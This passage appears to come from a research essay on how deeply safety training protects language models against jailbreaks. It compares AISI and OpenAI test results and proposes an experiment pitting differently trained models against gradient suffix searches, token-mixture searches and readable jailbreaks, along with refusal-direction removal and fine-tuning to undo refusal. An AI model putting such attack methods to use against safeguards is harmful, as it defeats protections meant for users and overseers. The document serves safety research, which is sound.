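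AISI attributes progress like the second system's to several changes, including better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses, so the system's refusal training may not be much deeper. Attack time can also vary within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations, and calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". Developers can also concentrate refusal training on biology, so the classifiers may account for only part of the gap.

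A separate filter checks the request or the reply and can block it whatever the model does, so an attack has to get past both the filter and the model's own refusal. If an attack gets past refusal 50% of the time and past an independent filter 2% of the time, it succeeds 1% of the time overall. In another system, the same attack might get past refusal only 5% of the time but past a weaker independent filter 20% of the time, which also gives 1%. An outside tester would see no difference, although refusal fails ten times as often in the first system.

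OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes protection in layers, with trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection of misuse. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and the newer Astra refused 91.5%, a gain the company credits to training. Yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in any area, including cyberattacks. The other layers may have stopped much of what the model would have answered. However, the two tests used different attacks, and an attack can succeed on many requests without reaching the 75% needed to count as universal.

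Tests of GPT-5.5 show how much a result can depend on the tester. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it with either random or expert-assembled attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts did find one, which worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. The results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the two tests.

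More capable models aren't reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. The comparison mixes models from different developers, so robustness could still increase with ability within one family, such as Gemma 3.

With open weights, a user can leave out the filters, so only the changes made to the model itself remain. AISI reports that basic techniques can then remove trained refusals with few resources. A study of how deeply safety training is embedded should therefore use open models without filters.

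### A design that could isolate depth

Such a study could give copies of one base model different amounts of safety training, such as none, a quarter, half or all of a fixed set of examples, and keep the rest of the training the same. Using checkpoints like those Yang and colleagues used would take less compute, but the strength of the defense and the length of training would then vary together.

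The copies should differ in the kind of safety training as well as the amount, because more training might increase depth in the response, the layers and the weights together. Some copies should get training meant to deepen one of these, such as recovery training for the response or training against simulated fine-tuning for the weights. The researchers would then compare copies that refuse plain harmful requests equally often, so that differences in refusal rate couldn't explain differences in resistance to jailbreaks. Mia and colleagues likewise argue for measuring safety on plain requests separately from resistance to jailbreaks. Four amounts of training, three kinds and three random seeds would require up to 36 models, which is feasible with small ones.

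Each copy should face several families of attack:

- a suffix search with gradients and one without
- a search over token mixtures, scored after conversion to real tokens so that the projection gap counts
- readable jailbreaks written by people or by another model

All automated attacks would get the same compute, and the researchers would record success throughout each run. They would also test every search on problems with known solutions, as Carlini and colleagues did, and on a harmless goal such as making the model output a fixed word. If safety training also makes the harmless goal harder to reach, it has made the model harder to search in general.

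The judge should assess whether a reply contains the harmful help requested, regardless of how the reply begins. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs, so a strong search may fool the judge instead of the model. People should therefore check a sample of replies from every combination of attack and copy, without knowing which copy produced them.

The researchers would also compare each copy's predictions with the base model's at each token of a harmful answer, remove the refusal direction at some or all layers, and count the fine-tuning steps needed to undo refusal. If depth makes attacks harder, then among copies with equal refusal rates, these measurements should predict resistance to all the attack families. If only the gradient-guided suffix search gets harder, the training has probably hindered that search without making refusal more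 robust. The three kinds of depth could have different effects. For example, recovery training might slow every attack, while resistance to fine-tuning might make no difference to an attacker who can only change the prompt.
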